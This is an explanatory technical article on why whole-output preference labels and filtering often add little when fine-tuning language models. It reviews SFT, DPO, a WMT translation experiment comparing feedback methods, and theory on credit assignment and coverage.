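# Why whole-output preferences and filtering often add little when fine-tuning language models

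## Fine-tuning and the forms that feedback takes

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a fairly small, chosen set of examples, after much longer training on general text. It turns a model that merely continues text into one that translates, answers questions or writes code the way its developers want. In the simplest kind, the model learns only by imitating example outputs. Developers often also know, for example, that a reader preferred one answer to another or that a translation contains a mistake, and several methods use such judgements in training.

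Fine-tuning on the judgements does not reliably improve a model, even though they carry information that the bare outputs lack. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, fine-tuned translation models on one set of translations with and without quality labels. They found that two methods which learn from bad translations through whole-output labels gave no systematic improvement over plain imitation. They described this as a "challenge of attribution", because a label on a whole output doesn't show which part of the output earned it. Yet many developers train their models on preferences between whole outputs, and some report clear benefits. Judging whether attribution explains the disappointing cases requires knowing how each method uses a label to change the model.

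### Tokens and imitation

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "disguise", for instance, may enter the model as "dis" and "guise". Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of an entire output is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

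Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the output tokens before it, and $|y|$ the number of tokens in the output. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters that training adjusts. The model has no separate probability for the whole output, so any method that makes an output more or less likely must do so by changing the factors in this product.

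Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in the example outputs. It does this by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model currently does on the example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token contributes its own term. If a model gives the three tokens of an output probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their terms are about 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. The loss is about 3.22, and most of it comes from the least probable token. Each term is calculated the same way whether the token is good or mistaken. Zhang and colleagues point out that SFT can improve a model if the examples are better overall than its own outputs, but that SFT on worse examples can teach it to reproduce their errors.

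### Kinds of feedback on one answer

Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:20 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The model answers: "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. 14:20 plus 1 hour 35 minutes is 15:45. The train arrives at 15:45." The right time is 15:55. An annotator, either a person or another model, could respond to this answer in any of the following ways.

| Form of feedback | What the annotator supplies | What it applies to |
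|---|---|---|
| No label | Nothing; the answer stands as a bare example | – |
| Score | 2 out of 5 | The whole answer |
| Error flag | "Contains an error" | The whole answer |
| Preference pair | A verdict that a second answer, ending in 15:55, is better | Two whole answers |
| Span label | A mark on "15:45" in the second sentence | A stretch of text |
| Step label | First sentence right, second sentence wrong | Each step of the reasoning |
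| Correction | A new version with 15:55 in place of 15:45 | The changed text |

The score, the flag and the preference are whole-output, or sequence-level, labels. Unlike a span label, they don't distinguish the correct conversion of 95 minutes from the incorrect addition. Annotators who mark spans also have to make choices that the coarser labels don't require. For example, the last sentence of the answer faithfully copies a wrong result, and annotators might reasonably disagree about whether to mark it too. When a model reasons in steps, researchers call feedback on each step process supervision, and they call feedback on only the finished output outcome supervision.

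Fine-grained labels are easy to convert into coarse ones. Professional translators who assess machine translation under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme mark each error span and grade its severity. A major error gets 5 points, most minor errors get 1, minor punctuation errors get 0.1, and text that isn't a translation at all gets 25. The sum is the score for the whole translation. It can be converted into an error flag, which is set if the sum is above zero, or a preference pair, in which the translation with the lower sum is preferred. But the original marks can't be recovered from the sum, because a sum of 5 may come from one major error or five minor ones, anywhere in the text.

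The difference between these forms of feedback is larger for long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare pairs of long answers from one model, highlight the spans they liked or disliked, and tick the reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, which also gave the researchers corrections. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per answer, whereas comparing two answers yielded only one bit of information.

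The oldest and simplest way to use a whole-output label is filter-then-train, in which the developer discards the outputs that the annotator judged bad and runs SFT on the rest. If the label is an error flag, the developer discards the flagged outputs. If it is a score, the developer has to pick a threshold. In a common variant, rejection sampling, the model generates many outputs for each prompt and the developer trains on only the best-scoring ones. In both methods, the label affects only which outputs are selected, and training then uses the ordinary SFT loss, which treats every token in those outputs the same way.

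### Direct Preference Optimization

Filtering needs only a judgment on each output, while a preference pair compares two. Until 2023, developers usually trained on such pairs using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained a separate reward model to predict which output people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes outputs and is trained to increase the rewards the reward model predicts for them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss computed directly on the pairs.

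Their method, DPO for short, rests on an assumption about how preferences arise, the Bradley–Terry model. Each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x, y)$, a single number, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

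The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three units higher wins 95% of the time. Raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't change these probabilities.

The second ingredient comes from RLHF. There the model seeks high reward but pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which the training starts. A positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the model which strikes this balance perfectly, the reward of an output equals $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two outputs for the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference.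 What remains contains only probabilities that one can compute from the two models. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in an output's log-probability since training began. The DPO loss for one preference pair is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \, \big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred output (the winner) and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one (the loser). Training reduces the average loss over all pairs in the dataset, which brings the model's probabilities closer to the recorded preferences. At the start, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training $\Delta(y_w)$ is 2, so the winner is about seven times as likely as before, and $\Delta(y_l)$ is −3. The difference is 5, multiplying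 it by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.5, and the loss is now about 0.47.

DPO measures the gap between winner and loser relative to the reference model, so it gives no credit for a winner that was already likely before training, only for widening the gap since then. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the fine-tuning stages that follow general training), Lambert explains that a large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference, while a small one lets it move far away and over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the pairs came from the reference model. For pairs from another model, they advised first running SFT on the preferred outputs and using the resulting model as the reference.

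Each log-probability in the DPO loss is a sum over tokens, as in SFT, so a single preference between two outputs trains the model on every token of both. Dozens of variants alter the formula. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned a range of them under a common protocol and found that none clearly beat DPO, so DPO is a fair representative of the family.

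### Where the outputs come from

A model can learn from its own outputs or from outputs produced elsewhere. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call preference pairs on-policy if the model being trained generated both candidates, and off-policy if the pairs come from a static dataset. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts.) The same distinction applies to SFT, where translations by other systems are off-policy for any model that learns from them.

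The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" are used more loosely than their definitions. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as off-policy because it samples no new outputs during training. Pairs that a developer samples from the model just before DPO are on-policy at first, but they stop reflecting the model's current outputs as it changes. Online variants of DPO avoid this by sampling pairs from the current model throughout training.

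Where the training data comes from limits what a model can learn from feedback. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), if a model's important failures occur only when it continues its own partial outputs, training on a curated set of pairs may improve how it ranks the outputs in those pairs but leave the failures largely unchanged. A preference method can therefore perform poorly for reasons unrelated to how coarse its labels are.

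### DPO from 2023 to 2026

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF did, and matched or improved on RLHF in summarisation and short dialogue. According to Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, people didn't find the data and settings that made DPO work until about autumn 2023. Before that, most openly released "aligned" models had gone through SFT alone.

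DPO is now one of several components of post-training, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with SFT and reinforcement learning as the three typical ones. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, were trained with DPO on reasoning traces after SFT, and *EngGPT2* (2026) also describes a DPO-type stage after SFT. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers ran two DPO stages without a separate SFT stage before them, because they found that off-policy preference data took fewer resources than reinforcement learning to fix such things as output format and how the model describes its own identity.

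Several teams have moved to training on newly generated outputs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports DPO on a fixed set of 245,898 pairs judged by another language model, followed by an online stage. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) adapts an offline preference method for translation to work online, with eight new candidates per source text at each update. In *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), a reward model assigns a probability to each preference, so that a 55% preference changes the model less than a confident one. All of these labels still apply to whole outputs. Lambert thinks that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

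### What a fair test requires

If scores rise after a developer adds a DPO stage, the developer knows that the stage helped but not whether the preference labels did, because the stage also added new prompts, new outputs (often from stronger models) and more training. Isolating the effect of the labels requires training two copies of the same starting model on the same outputs, one with the labels and one without.

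For preference pairs, the baseline without labels is SFT on both outputs of every pair. SFT on the preferred outputs alone already uses the labels as a filter. Comparing these two measures the benefit of selection, and only comparing the second with DPO measures what the contrast with the dispreferred output adds. Because filtering shrinks the dataset, it also needs to be compared with SFT on a random subset of the same size, which shows how much of any change comes from having fewer examples.

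The baseline and the preference method also need equal tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates (the size of each training step) per scenario, many of the advantages that earlier papers had claimed for one preference loss over another disappeared. Tuning only the preference method can make its labels look more useful than they are, and tuning only the baseline can have the opposite effect.

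Comparisons between forms of feedback have the same problem. CH-Wang and colleagues compared training on edits with training on ordinary preference pairs, but the edited answers were new text that the preference pairs did not include, so a difference in quality could reflect the text as well as the finer feedback. The translation data of Zhang and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison. About ten systems had translated each source text, and annotators had marked the errors in every translation. The researchers could use those marks in full, reduce them to one score per translation, or ignore them.

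## A translation experiment in which extra labels did not reliably help

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, holds a competition in which many systems translate the same texts. Professional translators mark the errors in the leading systems' output using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. Researchers use the marks to evaluate the systems and, as *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) notes, to check automatic quality metrics against human judgement. Zhang and colleagues instead used the 2020 and 2021 marks as training data.

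### The annotated translations and the starting models

An MQM annotation gives each marked error a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a system wrote "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise" instead of "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity", and the annotation marks "a story about" and "disguise" as errors. If one of these errors is major and the other minor, the translation's MQM score is 5 + 1 = 6.

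The dataset had about 28,000 annotated English-to-German translations of 2,900 source texts and about 31,000 Chinese-to-English translations of 3,100 texts. The translations averaged about 40 tokens, and the marked errors covered on average only 11.0% of a German translation and 13.6% of an English one.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each language pair. Both models had 602 million parameters and had been trained only to translate, on a corpus of 296 million sentence-level examples. The competition systems were better than these models on average, so a model could improve just by imitating them. But the quality of the systems varied a lot. On COMET, an automatic metric on which higher is better, the starting English–German model scored 0.406 on these source texts, while the competing systems ranged from 0.192 to 0.641.

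### Five ways to use the same annotations

The comparison included one method that ignores the annotations, three that reduce them to whole-output labels, and one that uses the marked spans, Training with Annotations (TWA). The methods would treat the "blessing in disguise" translation very differently:

| Method | What it uses from the annotations | What happens to the translation that scored 6 |
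|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing | The model learns to imitate all of it |
| Filter + SFT | Whether the translation has any error | The researchers discard it |
| TWA-seq | Whether the translation has any error | Training lowers the probability of the whole translation |
| DPO | Which of two translations has the lower score | It loses to a translation that scored 1 and beats one that scored 10 |
| TWA | The marked spans and their severity | Training lowers the probability of the two marked spans and raises that of "Give me" |

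TWA-seq uses the ordinary SFT loss on error-free translations and the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − *p*), on all others, where *p* is the probability of the whole translation. The unlikelihood loss is large when *p* is close to 1 and almost zero when *p* is small. If a model gives each token of a 39-token translation a probability of 0.8, then *p* is about 0.00017, and the unlikelihood loss pushes the log-probability down about one six-thousandth as hard as the SFT loss would push it up. So the unlikelihood loss has a strong effect only on faulty translations that the model would already produce almost word for word, and TWA-seq comes close to discarding the other faulty ones.

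For DPO, the researchers paired every two translations of the same source text that had different MQM scores, so ten translations of a text give up to 45 pairs.

They also ran most of the methods a second time with the human reference translations added, one per source text. They treated the references as free of errors and, for DPO, as better than every system's translation. Filter + SFT and TWA-seq appear only in this second round.

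### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on the 2023 competition texts, 600 for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English, using two automatic metrics. MetricX-23 compares a translation with a human reference, and lower scores are better. COMET-20 compares the translation with both the reference and the source text. The number in brackets is the method's significance rank, which they calculated separately for each metric, language pair and choice of training text.

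| Method | MetricX ↓, En–De | MetricX ↓, Zh–En | COMET ↑, En–De | COMET ↑, Zh–En |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.203 | 4.938 | 0.429 | 0.066 |
| **System translations only** | | | | |
| SFT | 3.573 (2) | 4.253 (2) | 0.481 (2) | 0.255 (2) |
| DPO | 3.792 (2) | 4.072 (1) | 0.455 (3) | 0.113 (3) |
| TWA | 2.944 (1) | 4.091 (1) | 0.507 (1) | 0.277 (1) |
| **With human references added** | | | | |
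| SFT | 3.159 (3) | 4.094 (3) | 0.491 (2) | 0.271 (2) |
| DPO | 3.564 (4) | 4.063 (2) | 0.442 (3) | 0.113 (3) |
| Filter + SFT | 2.950 (2) | 4.004 (2) | 0.499 (2) | 0.289 (1) |
| TWA-seq | 3.158 (3) | 3.993 (1) | 0.485 (2) | 0.284 (1) |
| TWA | 2.882 (1) | 3.965 (1) | 0.513 (1) | 0.290 (1) |

Methods with the same rank did not differ significantly. A method drops to the next rank if it differs significantly from at least one method in the rank above, so two methods in neighbouring ranks may not differ significantly from each other.

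All the methods improved on the starting model. With system translations only, DPO shared a rank with SFT on MetricX for English–German and was significantly worse on COMET. For Chinese–English, DPO had the better MetricX score (4.072 against 4.253) but the worse COMET score (0.113 against 0.255). When the references were added, DPO was worse than SFT on both metrics for English–German, and the two metrics still favored different methods for Chinese–English.

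How the researchers chose which version of each model to test may have contributed to this disagreement. Every 500 training steps, they averaged MetricX and negative COMET on a validation set, and kept the version with the best average. MetricX scores vary much more than COMET scores, so they had more influence on the average. The researchers could therefore have kept a version with a good MetricX score despite its poor COMET score.

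For English–German, TWA-seq and SFT had nearly identical MetricX scores and the same COMET rank. For Chinese–English, TWA-seq did better than SFT on both metrics. These mixed results for DPO and TWA-seq led Zhang and colleagues to their conclusion about attribution.

Their conclusion doesn't extend to filtering. Filter + SFT beat SFT on MetricX in both language pairs and on COMET for Chinese–English, and shared a rank with it on COMET for English–German. So a single yes-or-no label on each translation helped in choosing what to imitate. TWA-seq used the same labels and translations, and differed only in training against the faulty translations instead of dropping them. That made it worse than Filter + SFT on MetricX for English–German. For Chinese–English, it was ahead by just 0.011 on MetricX and level on COMET. TWA-seq therefore didn't reliably extract whatever the model could have learned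 from the faulty translations.

Better text helped more than whole-output labels. Adding the references to plain SFT improved the English–German MetricX score by 0.41, and filtering improved it by a further 0.21. For Chinese–English, the gains were 0.16 and 0.09.

For English–German, TWA came first on both metrics, which shows that the annotations contained more useful information than DPO and TWA-seq used. The evidence from Chinese–English is weaker. With the references included, TWA shared the top rank with TWA-seq on MetricX and with both TWA-seq and Filter + SFT on COMET. If coarse labels were the main obstacle, we would expect span labels to have a clear advantage there too, since errors covered a similar share of the text.

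### How the choice of pairs changed DPO

Before settling on their DPO setup, Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of building the preference pairs for English–German. Some ranked translations by the sum of their error points, and others by the mean.

| Preferred output | Dispreferred output | Score used | MetricX ↓ | COMET ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Best system translation | Mean | 6.259 | 0.083 |
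| Reference | Worst system translation | Mean | 5.540 | 0.174 |
| Reference | Every system translation | Mean | 5.575 | 0.157 |
| Better system translation | Worse system translation | Mean | 3.753 | 0.455 |
| Reference or better system translation | Worse system translation | Mean | 3.739 | 0.442 |
| Better system translation | Worse system translation | Sum | 3.792 | 0.455 |
| Reference or better system translation | Worse system translation | Sum | 3.564 | 0.442 |

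When the human reference was always the preferred output, DPO made the model much worse than before fine-tuning. MetricX rose from 4.2 to between 5.5 and 6.3, and COMET fell from 0.429 to below 0.2. Too few pairs can't fully explain this, because pairing the reference with every system translation gave about ten pairs per source text and still produced a MetricX score of 5.575. Pairs of system translations worked far better. Adding reference pairs to these improved MetricX slightly but lowered COMET.

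All seven setups used whole-output labels, so they all had the attribution problem. Their MetricX scores still differed by up to 2.7 points, depending on which outputs the researchers paired. Attribution is supposed to explain a much smaller gap, the 0.2 to 0.4 points between DPO and SFT in the main English–German comparison.

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) reports a similar failure with Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that is popular in translation research. When the researchers always made the human reference the preferred output, CPO made the model worse on every metric, including the one used to choose the pairs. When they always preferred the model's own translation, CPO did no better than SFT on those same translations.

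### Was it a fair test of DPO?

The search over pairs gave DPO an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues compared the seven setups on the English–German test set itself and used the one with the best MetricX score in the main experiment. DPO still did worse than SFT on that test set.

In other ways they tuned DPO very little. They kept β at 0.1 and did not search over it as Gorbatovski and colleagues did. They also used the same learning rate, 0.000002, for DPO and SFT. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a later study of summarisation, used learning rates 100 to 200 times lower for DPO than for SFT. Its training setup was different, so its values don't carry over directly, but the two losses may well need different settings. For Chinese–English, Zhang and colleagues report no search over pairs.

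The DPO model's starting point also matters. The pairs came from other models, and Rafailov and colleagues advised an initial SFT step for such pairs, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe one. The DPO model therefore didn't directly imitate the better translations, which is how SFT made its gains. The experiment compares DPO with SFT, but it doesn't show what DPO would add after SFT, which is how most developers use it. TWA-seq is a cleaner test in this respect because it keeps the SFT loss for the good translations.

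### The limits of one translation experiment

Zhang and colleagues used both MetricX-23 and COMET-20 to guard against the quirks of either metric, but they report no human ratings of the fine-tuned models. Without those ratings, the Chinese–English result for DPO is hard to interpret because we can't tell which metric was right. MetricX-23 was trained on the same 2020 and 2021 MQM annotations that the researchers used for fine-tuning, while COMET-20 was not.

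Both metrics also depend on reference translations, which can make them misleading. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model for English–Hindi translation at Amazon. Their best method raised the share of translations that passed all of the human reviewers' quality checks by 13.8 percentage points, but it scored lowest of all their methods on three reference-based metrics, including a version of COMET. The references were corrected versions of an older system's output, so the metrics penalised a model for moving away from that system's wording. The WMT references don't have this problem, but the example shows how much reference-based scores can differ from reviewers' judgements.

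The significance tests in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues account for the choice of test texts, but not for chance variation between training runs. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods could easily change if someone repeated the training.

Translation is also an unusual task because the source text fixes most of the content, outputs are short, and competing translations often share most of their words. Two long answers to an open question may differ in almost everything, and a preference between them may concern the tone or structure of the whole text instead of a few wrong words. Small specialised models may respond to labels differently from large general ones. None of the training translations came from the fine-tuned models, so the data may not have contained the mistakes that these models made most often.

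### Later tests with larger models

Several later studies compared whole-output feedback with SFT on larger models. They also changed the data and often the loss, so they test whether the pattern holds more widely but are not exact replications.

Dhaipule and colleagues ran the study closest in scale to current models, fine-tuning a model with 120 billion parameters. Each preference pair was an old system's translation and a human correction of it. A language model checked the tuned model's translations for seven kinds of error, and the researchers measured the share that passed all seven. With β tuned, DPO lowered this share by 0.4 percentage points for English–Hindi and 0.2 for English–Turkish, both well within the variation between repeated runs of the trained model. SFT on the corrections alone, reported only for Hindi, raised the share by 1.8 points. Learning from the contrast between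 the two outputs was therefore no better than imitating the preferred one.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that coarse labels caused the failure. The new model's translations were already better than the old corrections in most respects, so the preferred outputs were poor targets. The researchers also trained on the same pairs with a different loss that tends to make both outputs less likely while protecting the model's own original translation. This loss raised the pass rate for Hindi translations by 7.4 percentage points, even though it too used only whole outputs. The gains were in style and fluency, but the pass rate for accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

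*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared contrastive preference optimization (CPO) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on three models of 1.3 to 9 billion parameters. On the 2024 English–German test, CPO scored lower than SFT on COMET-22 with all three models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, CPO scored 70.65, compared with 72.18 for SFT and 71.80 before fine-tuning. CPO scored higher than SFT on xCOMET with two of the models, but xCOMET had also been used to choose the preferred outputs. Two professional translators then rated 200 translations from the smallest model on a scale of 0 to 100. One gave CPO an average of 59.5 and SFT 64.5, and the other gave them 53.2 and 54.2. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (2025) also found that CPO did worse than instruction tuning in adapting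 an 8-billion-parameter model to Lebanese Arabic.

Outside translation, Huang and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to write summaries that stick to the facts in a document. They scored the summaries from 0 to 1 with a fact-checking model. On 11 datasets that differed from the training data, DPO and SFT were never more than 0.01 apart. On new examples from the training dataset, DPO scored higher with all three models, but by 0.011 at most. The researchers also trained models to predict whether a whole summary was factual, then removed the part that made the prediction and used the models to write summaries. These models did worse than SFT in every comparison, while models trained the same way to judge individual tokens did better than SFT on the 11 datasets.

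But whole-output feedback sometimes helps in translation. In the human ratings collected by Ramos and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a single score for each newly generated translation averaged 66.8 and 57.6, above SFT with both translators. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) also reports a gain, for a 7-billion-parameter model that was already strong. SFT on whichever of several candidate translations had the highest COMET score lowered quality by 0.4 to 0.7 points on three metrics, while a calibration method that also used COMET raised it by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

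## What a whole-output label leaves undetermined

The translation results only partly support the attribution explanation. A whole-output label does not give the location of a fault, but a learner might be able to infer it by comparing many labelled outputs. Theorists have reached very different answers about whether this is possible, under different assumptions.

The attribution problem is the difficulty of telling which tokens are responsible for the whole output's label. Reinforcement learning researchers call its general form credit assignment. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives an example from manufacturing in which a semiconductor wafer fails its final test after a hundred fabrication steps, and engineers must find which step caused the defect.

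Feedback can also fail for reasons unrelated to attribution. One is label noise, as when a careless annotator approves the answer that puts the train's arrival at 15:45 instead of 15:55. Asking more annotators reduces noise, but even if a hundred of them correctly flag the answer, the learner still has to work out that "15:45" is the error. Annotators might also consistently reward something the developer doesn't want, such as length. A learner that traced this preference to exactly the right sentences would still learn the wrong lesson.

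The attribution problem discussed here arises within a single example. In machine learning, "attribution" can also refer to training-data attribution, where researchers look for the training examples that caused a trained model's behavior.

### Counting the possible locations

Suppose a translation has 40 tokens, about the average in the WMT data, and contains exactly one error, which covers an unbroken stretch of text. The error could be any of the 40 single tokens, any of the 39 pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on up to the whole translation, which makes 40 × 41 / 2 = 820 possible spans. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 820, or about 9.7 bits of information. A learner gets one bit from a yes-or-no answer if both answers were equally likely.

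The label "contains an error" gives at most one bit on average, and only when half of all outputs contain errors. If 90% do, it gives 0.47 bits. This information concerns only whether there is an error, so a learner who already knew there was one still has the same 820 candidates after seeing the label.

Other whole-output labels give only slightly more information. A score from 1 to 5 gives at most 2.3 bits. A preference between two outputs gives at most one bit, and the reason for it may lie in either output. If the translation contains two separate errors instead of one, there are 101,270 possible pairs of spans, and locating both takes 16.6 bits.

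These figures are for a learner that knows nothing about language. Errors tend to be short, and if none is longer than five tokens, only 190 spans remain, or 7.6 bits. A model that already translates well could narrow the search further, since its knowledge of the language makes "disguise" more likely to be the error than "Give me". But SFT, the unlikelihood loss and DPO have no separate step that uses this knowledge to locate the error. Each applies one label to the log-probability of the entire output.

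### The argument, premise by premise

The case for attribution as the cause of disappointing results runs as follows:

1. Errors are local, so most tokens in a faulty output are fine.
2. The label is global and covers the whole output.
3. The loss must still treat every token in some way, because it can change an output's probability only through its tokens.
4. Therefore the loss treats some tokens wrongly.

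Suppose 4 of the 40 tokens in an output are wrong. SFT on that output raises the probability of all 40 tokens, including the 4 wrong ones. A loss that makes the whole output less likely also pushes down the probability of the 36 correct tokens. Discarding the output avoids both problems but loses the 36 correct tokens as training data.

The premise that errors are local holds well for the WMT translations, where the marked errors covered between 11% and 14% of the text, but it fails for several common kinds of fault. A translation that leaves out a sentence may contain no wrong token. A condescending answer may be condescending in every line, and an essay can put its points in a confusing order even though each paragraph reads well. Emadi makes a related point about proofs, where a step that looks irregular may be valid in context, so validity is a property of the whole sequence.

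Faults of tone and structure can belong to the whole output, and a finer label would not describe them better. If the tone is wrong throughout, making the entire answer less likely is roughly the right response. If a sentence is missing, an annotator who marks spans needs a convention for marking text that isn't there. The attribution argument therefore gives reason to expect finer labels to help a lot with mistranslated words and false facts, but only a little with tone and structure.

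A whole-output label applies to the entire answer, but the learner receives it together with the text. If two answers about the train are identical except that one ends in 15:45 and the other in 15:55, a preference between them locates the error exactly. How precisely a preference locates an error therefore depends on which outputs the developer chose to compare.

The third premise is also true, since even leaving a token alone is a way of treating it. But the argument doesn't cover what happens over a whole dataset. A loss may lower the probability of "Give me" in one faulty translation and raise it in ten good ones. Treating single tokens wrongly can harm the trained model only if the mistakes don't average out across examples.

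### What many labels reveal together

Whole-output labels can indicate which phrase is wrong even when no annotator has marked a span. If 60% of the translations in a dataset are flagged as containing an error, then about 60% of the translations with a harmless phrase will be flagged, compared with all of those with a phrase that is always wrong. When a phrase occurs in six translations and all six are flagged, chance is an unlikely explanation, because this would happen to a harmless phrase less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

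The same inference requires far more data when errors are common. If 95% of outputs contain an error, a phrase must occur 59 times, always in flagged outputs, before the evidence against it is as strong. Long outputs are more likely to contain an error because they have more places for one to occur. Real datasets also contain many phrases, and a 5% threshold would wrongly identify about 500 of 10,000 harmless ones as harmful. Reducing these false positives requires more evidence about each phrase.

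More labels don't help if the possible errors always appear together. If every translation with "disguise" also has "a story about", flagging more translations can't show which of the two is wrong. The learner needs translations that contain one without the other. WMT has about ten translations per source text, which provide some of this variation.

Several outputs for one prompt give less information than the same number of independent outputs, because they tend to share mistakes. Emadi calculates the effect for a learner that estimates how often a model succeeds from a given starting point. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.2, ten attempts give as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number gives only as much as five.

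### Coverage

Theorists have worked out when this kind of comparison succeeds, and their results use terms from reinforcement learning. A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps, and the horizon *H* is the number of steps in it. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. The goal is a high total reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token or the next line of reasoning. Process supervision supplies the reward for each step, while outcome supervision supplies only the total.

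Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that are polynomial in *H*, if the data have good coverage. Coverage is a matter of whether the data contain enough examples of what the improved model will do. Write $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the probability that a model $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $\mu$ for the model that produced the data. The step-level coverage coefficient is the worst ratio between the two:

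$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

A step-level coverage coefficient of 2 means that the improved model takes no step more than twice as often as that step appears in the data. Whole-trajectory coverage is the same ratio for complete sequences, and it can be much larger. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the choices in the data were made by coin flip, and the improved model always picks the right option. The right option appears half the time at each step, so step-level coverage is 2. A trajectory with all 20 right options appears once in 2²⁰ on average, so whole-trajectory coverage is 1,048,576.

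Before this result, many researchers assumed that learning from totals required whole-trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues showed that step-level coverage is enough, using a simple procedure. The learner looks for a reward function $r$ whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals $R_i$ as closely as possible:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^{(i)}, a_h^{(i)}) - R_i \Big)^2$$

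It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of data and passes the result to any algorithm designed for process supervision. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a model $\pi$ is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. To keep the same guarantee, a learner needs eight times as many trajectories when the horizon doubles.

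Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel. They might credit step 3 with 0.2 too much and step 7 with 0.2 too little, so that the totals match the data while both steps are wrong. The proof addresses this using states that many trajectories pass through. What follows such a state doesn't depend on how the trajectory reached it, so the data combine many different beginnings with many different endings. If the fitted rewards were wrong by different amounts for different beginnings, some combinations would produce the wrong total, and the fit would be poor. So the error before a frequently visited state must be nearly the same for every beginning, and the error after it must be nearly the opposite for every ending. This argument might not apply to states that are rare in the data, but with good coverage the improved model rarely visits them either.

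So the learner doesn't have to find the true reward of every step. It can assign some credit to the wrong steps without harm, as long as the totals remain accurate for the models under consideration. Jia and colleagues concluded that any gap in practice between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a basic lack of information in the labels. They also extended the analysis to preferences and proved a bound for DPO that uses step-level coverage.

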